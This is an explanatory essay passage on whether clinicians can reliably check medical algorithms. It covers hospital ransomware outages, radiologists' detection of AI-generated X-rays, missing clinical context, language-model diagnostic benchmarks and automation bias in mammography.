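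The three researchers identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. News coverage of 31 of the attacks mentioned diverted ambulances or delays to scheduled care. The researchers linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They then looked at patients already in hospital on the day the attack came to light. The hospital had admitted them before it knew of any attack, so it could not have selected the healthier ones.

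A simple comparison with patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks would be unfair, because people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker. The researchers dealt with this by making the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracting one difference from the other:

extra deaths = (still in hospital − already discharged, at attacked hospitals) − (still in hospital − already discharged, at other hospitals)

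Each term in brackets is a difference between two death rates, and "discharged" includes patients who had died before the attack. One set of comparison hospitals was in the same state as the attacked hospital but in a different region, so that they would not receive its diverted patients. The hospitals in the other set were themselves attacked at least five weeks later.

In the appendix to their published paper, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised in-hospital mortality by 1.27 percentage points using the first set of comparison hospitals and 1.40 points using the second. That is about 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in hospital when the attack began. The estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000. Leaving out two large attacks that each hit several hospitals lowers the estimates slightly, to 1.15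 and 1.26 points, and the first then just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives the increase in deaths as 34% to 38%. Those percentages are relative to average death rates of 3.74% and 3.64%. But patients who are still in hospital on a given day have a higher death rate than average even without an attack. In the first comparison, their rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher than that of patients whose stays had already ended, before any adjustment for how ill they were. Relative to these patients' own usual death rate, the increase is probably between 20% and 25%. The number of extra deaths per 1,000 patients is the same either way.

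The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died during attacks might therefore have died soon afterwards anyway. Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, but Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among people already admitted there.

Clinicians kept the attacked hospitals open, but they could not fully make up for the systems they had lost. In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found no change in staffing levels at these hospitals compared with the others. Patient volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week, yet more of the patients already admitted when the attacks began died.

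The study cannot show how much of this harm, if any, came from losing algorithms, because a severe attack can cut off access to records, laboratory results and scanners along with the alerts and risk scores that depend on them. Losing access to a patient's blood results is a bigger problem for a doctor than losing the sepsis score.

### The attack on London's blood tests

An attack on a supplier can badly disrupt a hospital even when the attackers never touch its wards. Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, a criminal group called Qilin attacked it with ransomware, and hospitals could no longer get blood tests at the normal speed.

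The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The Independent reported that it also delayed more than 1,000 cancer treatments and led hospitals to postpone more than 1,000 operations. In a separate article, The Independent reported that health officials had later confirmed harm to 170 patients.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, which it attributed to the attack. In its statement in The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*, the hospital does not call the delay the sole cause or estimate whether the patient would have lived without it.

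The doctors in London could still examine their patients and use their own judgement, but an examination cannot measure a patient's potassium level. They lacked evidence that any algorithm would also have needed, so they could not have served as its backup in the way people usually imagine, by doing the algorithm's job.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on hospitals are now common. The research firm Comparitech counted 134 confirmed ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026). Some of these attacks mainly expose data, and others stop care.

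In Mississippi, the February 2026 attack closed all 35 of the medical centre's clinics except a dialysis clinic, which stayed open according to *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack* (Hughes, 2026). Emergency rooms kept working, and clinicians wrote on paper because they had no electronic records. AP's *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026) reported that one man with lymphoma drove three hours for blood tests and chemotherapy and could get neither. The clinics reopened on 2 March, after being closed for more than a week.

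In April a cyberattack forced Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts to turn ambulances away and work on paper. Hughes, in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare*, reports that surgery went ahead as planned and laboratory work continued slowly, but the organisation's pharmacies could not fill prescriptions. The hospital expected to work this way for another two weeks. The University of New Mexico recovered much faster in October. It diverted ambulances on a Monday and had all its health facilities working again by Wednesday, according to Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*.

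Monadnock Community Hospital, with 25 beds in rural New Hampshire, had a longer outage that began on 8 November 2026. The hospital has called it only a "cyber incident", so the cause may not be ransomware. Doctors' offices and the emergency department stayed open, but the hospital cancelled laboratory and radiology visits, according to The Keene Sentinel's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026). On 2 December those visits and some major operations were still unavailable, and ambulances were still going elsewhere. Cheshire Medical Center in Keene received so many diverted patients that it asked ambulance crews to take less urgent cases to other hospitals. In The Keene Sentinel's *As Monadnock hospital grapples with ambulance diversion, Cheshire Medical feels the strain* (2026), the county's ambulance chief says most patients would go to Cheshire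 anyway.

These incidents tend to disrupt tests, scans and prescriptions quickly, although doctors can go on seeing patients for weeks with pen and paper.

### Working without the software

Staff can manage without some algorithms more easily than others. A radiologist can read an X-ray without a classifier if the scanner and screen still work. A doctor can calculate a simple risk formula by hand, given the measurements. A penicillin warning is harder to replace, because it is meant to catch what the doctor has forgotten, and the allergy may be listed only in a record that nobody can open. Staff must then ask the patient, who may be unconscious. If staff rely on a language model to summarise long histories, they lose both the summaries and the histories.

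Practice in working without computers also matters. Doctors in Mississippi had drilled for this, according to Lyngaas, and LouAnn Woodward, a vice chancellor at the centre, told AP that some of those in the room had been there long enough to "remember taking care of patients with pen and paper". Staff who have never worked that way have only the drills to draw on. If long reliance on software has also weakened their clinical skills, drills in filling out paper forms will not restore them.

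Many European hospitals seem poorly prepared to lose their electronic records. A Black Book Research survey asked 284 people who buy security products for hospitals how long their hospital could operate safely without its main electronic records. According to ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care*, 59% were confident of managing 24 hours, 32% of managing 48 hours and 14% of managing 72 hours. Only a quarter said their hospital had run a full simulation of clinical downtime in the past year. These are opinions, and security buyers may be more worried than their colleagues on the wards. Still, the Mississippi and Brockton outages both lasted far longer than 72 hours.

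A further risk arises when the systems return, because the electronic record has a gap until staff enter the notes they made on paper. An alert that checks for a recent dose of a drug will miss one given during the outage. The software is working correctly but on an incomplete history, so a clinician who remembers the outage has good reason to distrust it.

All this supports having clinicians who can do the work, which is different from having them review every output, since there is no output to review during an outage. A hospital could let software act alone on normal days and still keep a trained team ready to take over, much as it keeps generators for a power cut.

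A defender of routine review could reasonably reply that people need regular practice to stay competent, but only some kinds of review provide it. A radiologist who reads each mammogram before seeing the software's answer gets daily practice, while one who looks at the answer first and clicks "accept" gets very little, though both count as a human in the loop.

### How often radiologists notice a fake X-ray

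A person has to detect a false image while everything still appears to work. One recent study tested whether radiologists could recognise AI-generated X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes two separate sets of images, 264 in total, half of them real and half made by AI. The first set showed various parts of the body, with fakes made by ChatGPT. The second contained only chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, an image generator developed at Stanford.

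The 17 radiologists, from six countries, did not know at first what the study was about. After they rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. EMJ's *Radiologists Can Spot Fake Radiographs, But Not Always* reports that only 41% of the radiologists, or 7 of the 17, suspected that some images were AI-generated.

The researchers then told the radiologists that the set contained fakes and asked them to sort the images. Their average accuracy was 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. More experienced radiologists did no better than the others, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. Of four AI models given the same task, the best was GPT-4o, which had also made the fakes. It identified 85% of the images correctly.

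The 41% figure is probably higher than it would be in a hospital. The radiologists had many fakes in front of them, had just looked closely at image quality, and then heard a question that invited suspicion. A radiologist with one false image among a day's ordinary work would have none of these advantages. On the other hand, the participants had only the images and could not compare an X-ray with the same person's earlier ones, as radiologists often can in practice.

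The same radiologists identified the medical findings with about 92% accuracy and did equally well on real and fake images, so their skill at reading images did not protect them from the fakes. If a fake shows a broken wrist, a good radiologist will report a broken wrist. A second radiologist would probably agree, and so might a fracture-detection algorithm, because all of them would be looking at the same false image. The third premise of the case for human checking, that clinicians have evidence the algorithm lacks, fails here for the person who reads the image.

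This study used entirely fake images. Someone tampering with a real patient's scan might change only a small part of it and leave the rest authentic. That could make the change harder to see, so the 75% figure may not apply to altered scans.

### What a warning costs

Warning clinicians about fakes helped in the study, where half the images were fake. In a hospital, nearly all images are real, so a clinician's suspicion is more likely to be wrong, just as an alert is more likely to be a false alarm when the disease is rare.

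Suppose 10 of every 10,000 X-rays are fake, an invented and probably very high figure, and a warned radiologist judges 75% of the fakes and 75% of the real images correctly. The radiologist catches seven or eight of the fakes but also suspects about 2,500 real X-rays, so only about one in 330 suspected images is fake. Even a radiologist with the best score in the study, 92%, would suspect about 800 real images while catching nine fakes.

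No hospital could repeat that many X-rays. Radiologists would soon learn to ignore their doubts, or the hospital would tell them to. A general warning to watch for fakes is therefore of little use in routine work. It makes more sense for a short period when a hospital has a specific reason to suspect tampering, such as an intruder in its image storage system, because the share of fake images could then be much higher.

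Tampered text may be even harder to check. An accidental omission from a language model's summary is already hard to spot, and someone who tampered with the model could choose omissions that readers are unlikely to notice.

### Demonstrations and incidents

The X-ray study was a demonstration that skilled people can mistake a false image for a real one, but nobody treated a patient based on those images. The attacks in London, Mississippi and elsewhere were real, and the reported harm came from delays, cancelled care and stolen data rather than falsified diagnoses.

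We can learn a good deal about loss of service from counts of known attacks, but almost nothing about how often anyone falsifies a result. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. Someone who alters a scan has every reason to stay hidden, and a successful alteration would enter the record as an ordinary diagnosis. If the patient later turned out not to have the disease, staff might blame a misreading or a mix-up.

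Investigations after a break-in can also be slow. Intruders accessed or copied files at Cookeville Regional Medical Center in Tennessee over four days in July 2025, and the hospital began writing to the 337,917 people affected in April 2026. Comparitech's head of data research told Infosecurity Magazine that it can take a long time to work out which data an attack has affected. Detecting whether records were changed may be at least as hard as detecting whether they were copied, and doctors go on using the records in the meantime.

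Attackers' motives still suggest that hospitals will see more ransomware than falsified diagnoses. A criminal who locks a hospital's systems can demand payment to restore them. Falsifying one patient's result brings in no money by itself, and would mostly interest someone who wanted to hurt that patient, commit insurance fraud or discredit the hospital. Even a few such people could still do serious harm.

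### When the result does not fit the patient

The evidence so far suggests that clinicians are a good fallback when a system fails but are poor at detecting tampering. However, the extra deaths during ransomware attacks show that the fallback is only partial. The X-ray study also tested whether people can recognise a false image, while the patient's safety depends on whether anyone recognises a false diagnosis.

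The radiologist who reads an X-ray may never meet the patient, but the doctor who ordered it has usually examined them. If the report describes a badly broken hip and the patient has just walked in without pain, the doctor will not believe it. The doctor can't tell from the bedside whether the image was falsified or mislabelled, but the sensible response to either is to repeat the test. If tampering was the cause, repeating the test on separate equipment is safer, because the same system might falsify the second result as well.

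This reply is strong when the patient's condition is clear without the test, but weaker when the doctor ordered the test because the examination was inconclusive. Accurate results also often surprise doctors, and a doctor who rejected every surprising result would discard many of the most useful ones.

The harm also depends on whether the tampering adds a sign of cancer or hides one. A false sign of cancer usually leads to more tests, such as a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample. The biopsy gives staff a chance to discover the error before treatment begins, although the patient will have been badly frightened and had an unnecessary procedure. A false all-clear ends the search, though a seriously ill patient's symptoms may persuade a doctor to look again. In screening, most people feel well whether or not they have cancer, so neither the woman nor her doctor would have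 reason to doubt a mammogram from which the tumour had been removed.

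## Context blindness: facts the algorithm does not have

A doctor who reads a falsified scan has the same false evidence as the software. When the problem is context blindness, the doctor has a better chance of catching the error, because somebody in the room may know the fact that the software fails to use. Many people who want a clinician in the loop have this situation in mind. In *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (2025), for example, Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues see potential in the "collaborative intelligence of context-sensitive humans and narrowly focused machines".

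This hope depends on clinicians knowing the missing facts and using them well. Researchers have tested both, and the results are less encouraging than the usual examples.

### Four kinds of missing fact

An algorithm can lack a fact because nobody recorded it or because the software isn't connected to the record that contains it. The missing fact may also be about the hospital rather than the patient, or it may be something the patient wants.

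| Missing fact | Example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | A patient cannot afford their insulin | The patient, if somebody asks |
| The record has it, but the software does not receive it | A doctor noted a persistent cough, and the software sees only the chest X-ray | Anyone who opens the record |
| It concerns the place | The clinic has no blood for transfusions | Staff who work there |
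| It concerns what the patient wants | The patient refuses blood | The patient |

These categories overlap. A patient's refusal of blood is both a wish and a recorded fact if it is in a scanned letter that the software never receives.

Unrecorded facts are the hardest to study because the record gives no sign of them. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient who has lost control of their diabetes because they cannot afford insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin. A doctor who doesn't ask about money may prescribe a higher dose. The note will say that the doctor responded to high blood sugar with more insulin, which will look sensible to later readers. Software that relies on the record would probably recommend the higher dose too. According to *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial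 attributes of contextual Information*, clinicians also often fail to assess how well a patient manages everyday activities, and when they do assess it, they often leave it out of the electronic record.

### The patient who refuses blood

In the transfusion example from Crootof and colleagues, a program calculates risk as if blood were available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness or the clinic has no blood. In both cases, the program underestimates the risk because the patient will not receive a transfusion.

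The remedies differ, though. A doctor at the clinic may be able to send the patient to a hospital with a blood bank. The Jehovah's Witness will refuse blood there too, so doctor and patient have to discuss whether to go ahead and, if so, how to limit bleeding. The clinic's lack of blood affects everyone who has the treatment there, so one person could correct for it by changing the program's settings, but someone has to find out about refusals one patient at a time.

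Crootof and colleagues write that a physician who knows the relevant facts would "(ideally)" question the estimate. That requires knowing both that this patient refuses blood and that the program assumes blood is available. The physician can learn of the refusal by asking the patient, but a risk displayed as a single percentage does not reveal the program's assumption. A doctor who wrongly believes that the program has already taken the refusal from the record will not question the estimate.

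### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a model misled by missing context. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could read. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

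The team also tried a method that produced readable rules. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The link held in the data only because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

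The asthma rule does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. Asthma was one of the model's inputs, so it had that fact about the patient, but it lacked data on the treatment earlier patients had received. The 2015 study lists 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but none records hospital treatment. The hospitals presumably knew who had gone to intensive care, so this information seems to have been recorded but never reached the software.

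Adding hospital treatment as an input would not have solved the problem, because a doctor would use the model before deciding whether to admit the patient, when there is no treatment to enter. The doctor needs to know what would happen to the patient at home, and the records probably contained few patients with asthma and pneumonia whom doctors had sent home.

Doctors supplied the missing explanation at a project meeting, not while treating a patient. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked them about the rule at their next meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a real pattern. They suggested that, besides receiving intensive care, people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and so seek help sooner.

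A doctor with one patient and one score would have found the problem much harder to spot. The doctor would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but could not tell from a low score that asthma had lowered it, because the patient might also be young and have normal blood tests. A cautious doctor might admit the patient anyway, which would protect that patient without exposing the rule.

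The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in the networks but worried about similar patterns they could not see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could change its weight on asthma by hand.

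Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same patients. It draws a separate graph for the effect of each input and adds a few graphs for pairs of inputs. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Being readable did not make the model less accurate on these patients, since its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The case is good evidence that experts can use medical knowledge to find a model's mistakes when they can inspect the model itself before anyone uses it. It is much weaker evidence for checking outputs one at a time.

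### The broken leg

The general argument for overriding a formula is older than medical AI. In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that statistics about a group could be applied to an individual. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared formulas with expert judgment in a 1954 book, favoured statistics but gave the other side its most memorable example.

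Suppose a formula, based on a man's habits and background, gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Its designers probably left out broken legs because too few people in their data had one, and they could not have listed every other rare event that keeps people at home.

The broken-leg example is convincing partly because it is so easy. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken and conclude, without relying on a disputed theory, that the person is unlikely to go to the cinema. A patient's refusal of blood is similar, provided that the doctor knows what the program assumes. But a doctor who feels that a patient "looks too well" to have sepsis is relying on an impression that is much harder to check and whose effect on the risk is uncertain.

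Meehl replied that people see broken legs too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review in *Science* by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, sets out the evidence. In one study it discusses, clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain disease. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Using the same results, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced ones 58%. When they also received the rule's conclusions, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%.

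Both groups therefore did better with the rule than without it, but worse than the rule alone. In 100 cases the rule alone made 17 errors, and the experienced clinicians who could consult it made 25, so they must have introduced eight more errors than they corrected. Dawes and his colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. They thought that clinicians who overrode it more sparingly might do better than the formula, but said that nobody had tested this adequately.

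Real exceptions are rare, so even a low rate of false overrides can introduce more errors than the correct overrides fix. If 2% of patients have a fact that makes the algorithm's answer wrong, a doctor who finds three-quarters of those facts must keep false overrides below about 1.5% to reduce errors overall. Crootof and colleagues make a related point about fairness and efficiency. Every patient is different in some way, and if doctors adjust every recommendation, the hospital loses some accuracy and the consistency it wanted from the algorithm.

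The brain-disease study is limited as evidence about context because the clinicians had the same test results as the rule, with no extra fact like the broken leg. It shows that people depart from a good rule without a good reason, but not what they do when they have one. Other research also favours formulas. In the preface to a 1996 edition of his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a review of 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5% found informal clinical judgment more accurate. But the review compared people with formulas, and a person who checks a formula might still do better than either alone.

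### How often doctors find out

A doctor can use a fact about a patient's life only after learning it. To test whether doctors learn such facts, Saul Weiner, a physician in Chicago, and his colleagues sent actors on 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee between 2007 and 2009 (Moyer, 2010). The doctors had no algorithm to check, so the study measured what they found out for themselves.

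The actors followed four scripts. In every visit, the actor dropped one hint of a medical complication and another of a problem in the patient's life, such as trouble with money, transport or caring for a relative. Depending on the version of the script, a doctor who asked about a hint learned either nothing important or a fact that made the usual treatment wrong.

Doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. The researchers then judged whether each doctor's plan was free of errors.

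| What lay behind the hints | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing that changed the treatment | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A problem in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

When the right treatment depended on the patient's circumstances, the doctors chose it in fewer than one visit in four. They usually had to ask about those circumstances to choose correctly, but asking was often not enough, because some doctors heard the answer and did not change the plan. These are not error rates for ordinary practice, because there were only four scripts and the researchers had built an opportunity for error into every visit.

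Recordings of real visits give a somewhat better picture. In the 2020 study, patients at six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs carried audio recorders into 4,496 appointments with 666 clinicians. Trained listeners looked for signs, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, that something in a patient's life was interfering with care. They found 6,860, and clinicians asked about 55% of them. In one visit, a doctor asked why a patient's blood sugar had risen and learned that someone had twice stolen the patient's medicines from the entrance to the apartment. The doctor arranged for later deliveries to go to the clinic's pharmacy, and the patient's blood sugar improved.

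The clinicians' questions uncovered 2,164 relevant facts, and patients mentioned another 821 without being asked. The clinicians took account of 2,120 of these 2,985 facts, or 71%. That figure excludes facts that never came up. If the signs nobody asked about had a relevant fact behind them as often as the others did (57%), there were about 3,900 facts in all, and clinicians took account of 54% of them. The true share would be higher if clinicians asked mainly when they had good reason to suspect a problem.

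Patients seem to do better when clinicians take account of these facts. Four to six months later, the original problem had improved in 73% of cases where the plan addressed the patient's circumstances, and in 46% of cases where it did not. However, the clinicians who adapted their plans may have had easier cases. Regular feedback on the recordings, which some clinicians received, raised the share of known facts they addressed by only five percentage points, from 67% to 72%.

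Specialists have similar difficulties. Dutch doctors interviewed for *On paper it was a surgical success* agreed that a patient's circumstances matter but struggled to take them into account systematically. They also found it hard to distinguish circumstances from preferences, a distinction that can determine what a doctor should do. If a woman declines an operation because nobody can look after her husband while she recovers, the doctor may be able to arrange help. That help would not change her answer if she simply did not want the operation.

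Software can also remind doctors about context. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial covering 452 visits to 39 clinicians at two Chicago health centres. Patients answered seven questions about difficulties with their care before an appointment. A program combined the answers with signs from the record, such as missed tests, and showed the result to one group of clinicians. They included the relevant facts in their plans 57.7% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the others.

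The software did not improve patients' outcomes. The problems got better in 42.6% of cases with it and 48.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the program had facts about patients' lives, and clinicians who saw these facts on the screen still left more than four in ten of them out of the plan. The trial therefore complicates the usual division of labour, in which the human supplies context to a machine that has only the data.

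### Radiologists with and without the history

Another experiment tested how clinicians use context when they also have an AI prediction. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; working paper 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

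The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic program that uses only the image. Both the AI and the radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding. The researchers compared these probabilities with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Their main results concern two broad findings, including cloudiness in the lungs.

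Having the history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the experts' verdict by 4.0%. This was a small improvement, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts had also seen the history, which may have favoured radiologists who had it too.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average performance. The predictions made readings more accurate when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologists, without the AI, had been confident that a finding was absent. There was no clear sign that patients' histories helped radiologists use the AI better.

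Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

Here "own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the finding is present before seeing the AI's prediction, and *L* is the factor by which that prediction should multiply those odds. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would work out *L* after allowing for what they had already seen in the image. The best fit to the radiologists' answers had *d* close to 1 and *b* smaller than *d*, so they gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own view, although both were based on the same X-ray.

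Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or 20%. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and adds nothing new, so the correct *L* is 1 and the probability should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent counts the shadow twice and might take *L* to be 4. Even at half weight (*b* = 0.5), this doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%.

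Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. They expect far more cases would suit a radiologist with AI help if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. A hypothetical reader who did so perfectly would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

The experiment supports the premise that clinicians have useful evidence the algorithm lacks, but it shows that having this evidence is not enough to make a checker useful. A checker can lose more by misusing the algorithm's output than they gain from the extra evidence. The radiologists were also given the patient history, so they did not have to look for it.

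### Giving the facts to newer models

CheXpert could not read a doctor's notes, but many newer models can. A language model can take in the patient's history and laboratory results, and some can also take in images. If context blindness is just a lack of input, supplying the missing facts seems easier than relying on a clinician to remember them.

*MedClarify* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers removed one type of information at a time from written patient cases. A language model's diagnostic accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, by 16.6 points without imaging results, and by about 7 points when either the symptoms or the physical examination was removed. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), models of this type identify the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time when given a complete history.

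Real patients arrive with incomplete histories. Someone with a headache may not mention that it started within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A careful doctor would ask about this. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a large test in which researchers cut the available information from 100% to 20%. The share of cases in which a model indicated that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get longer. A clinician reading such an answer gets little warning that it is based on only a fifth of the information.

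Other researchers have tested whether models can collect the evidence themselves. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time. Those that obtained more of it were generally more accurate (correlation 0.69), though better models may simply be better at both. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, also finds that models perform well on complete cases but less well when evidence arrives step by step, and concludes that the main difficulty is now finding and using the right evidence rather than medical knowledge. *Hx2Dx* (2026) distinguishes failing to request the decisive finding from obtaining it and misinterpreting it.

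The best models have become good at asking the questions that a competent assessment must include. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated cases, each with a list of such questions. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the questions and reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but it completed only 44.1% of required actions. It met every requirement in 29.4% of cases, which was the best overall result. The average for all 31 models was 13.4%.

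Coverage of 90% is far above the 51% to 55% of hints that doctors followed up in Weiner's studies. The figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmark used simulated patients and a fixed list of questions, while the doctors had to pick up hints about a patient's life during a short appointment. But it is no longer safe to assume that a doctor will ask about something a model would miss.

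Extra information can also mislead a model. Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, added irrelevant details to ten invented cases, such as that the patient collected vintage teacups or had sighed wistfully during the consultation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its diagnosis in four of the ten cases, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o in three. Neither model had changed its diagnosis when Subedi only reworded the cases, so the added details were probably responsible. The models made the mistake Meehl described in people, treating an irrelevant detail as if it were decisive, like the broken leg in his example. The test was very small and used models from early 2025, and current ones may do better.

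### What fuller data would cure

When the record has a fact that the software lacks, a hospital can connect the two. If the model receives the doctor's notes, for example, it will take the cough into account when reading the X-ray. The new connection needs maintenance because it can break without anyone noticing, as the one behind the amiodarone reminder did. Some extra inputs also do harm. The original Epic sepsis model received doctors' antibiotic orders, so its scores partly repeated what the doctors already suspected. More data about a new patient also can't solve the asthma problem, because it doesn't show what would have happened to earlier patients without intensive care.

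Facts about a clinic or hospital are also fairly easy to supply. A clinic without a blood bank can enter that once, and the program can apply it to every patient. This is more reliable than expecting each doctor to remember what the program assumes. It works less well for facts that change from day to day. If a hospital runs short of blood on a Saturday night, the staff on duty will know before anyone updates the software.

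Connecting more databases cannot supply a fact that nobody has recorded. Somebody has to ask the patient, though it need not be a doctor. In the Chicago trial, a short questionnaire produced useful answers, although a research assistant helped 95% of the patients complete it. A language model can also ask follow-up questions. But patients may not want to tell a program that they cannot afford their medicine, and some facts, such as confusion or the smell of alcohol, are easiest to notice in person. Clinicians still have an advantage here, but only if they examine the patient and ask.

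Software can store a patient's wishes, such as a refusal of blood, and adjust the risk accordingly, which would correct the estimate in the transfusion example. But many patients have no settled wish until someone has explained the choices. Even if a model accurately predicted a patient's choice, the patient would still be entitled to choose something else. The patient needs to be in the loop for this decision, with a clinician who can explain the options and act on the answer. Wishes can also change, so someone should ask again before an operation even if the record already has an answer.

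## Whether clinicians notice that the algorithm is wrong

The fourth premise of the argument for human checking is that clinicians notice when the software is wrong. If they don't, they can't use information the software lacks to correct it. Researchers have tested this premise more directly than the others, usually by planting errors in an algorithm's output.

### Why a check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist might read "no fracture" on the screen and then look at the X-ray only long enough to agree. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from complacency, in which people wrongly assume that an automated system is running smoothly and stop watching for problems. A complacent radiologist might not wonder why the software has flagged no patients for several days.

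Clinicians may also miss errors because they lack the time to check or the information they need, as when a score appears without the data behind it. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, the software is in practice making the decision, even if its maker sells it as decision support.

These causes need different remedies. More staff would help a clinician who has no time, but not one who has no evidence. But an uncorrected error looks the same whatever the cause, and clinicians may not know the cause themselves. Janhonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI advice contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using the software. When interviewed, the clinicians denied that the advice had misled them.

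Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when it appears to come from a person. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. It lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

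In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

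The last column of this table combines the first two results with the 30% error rate of those 40 suggestions.

| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions changed to a wrong rating | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| 5 very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

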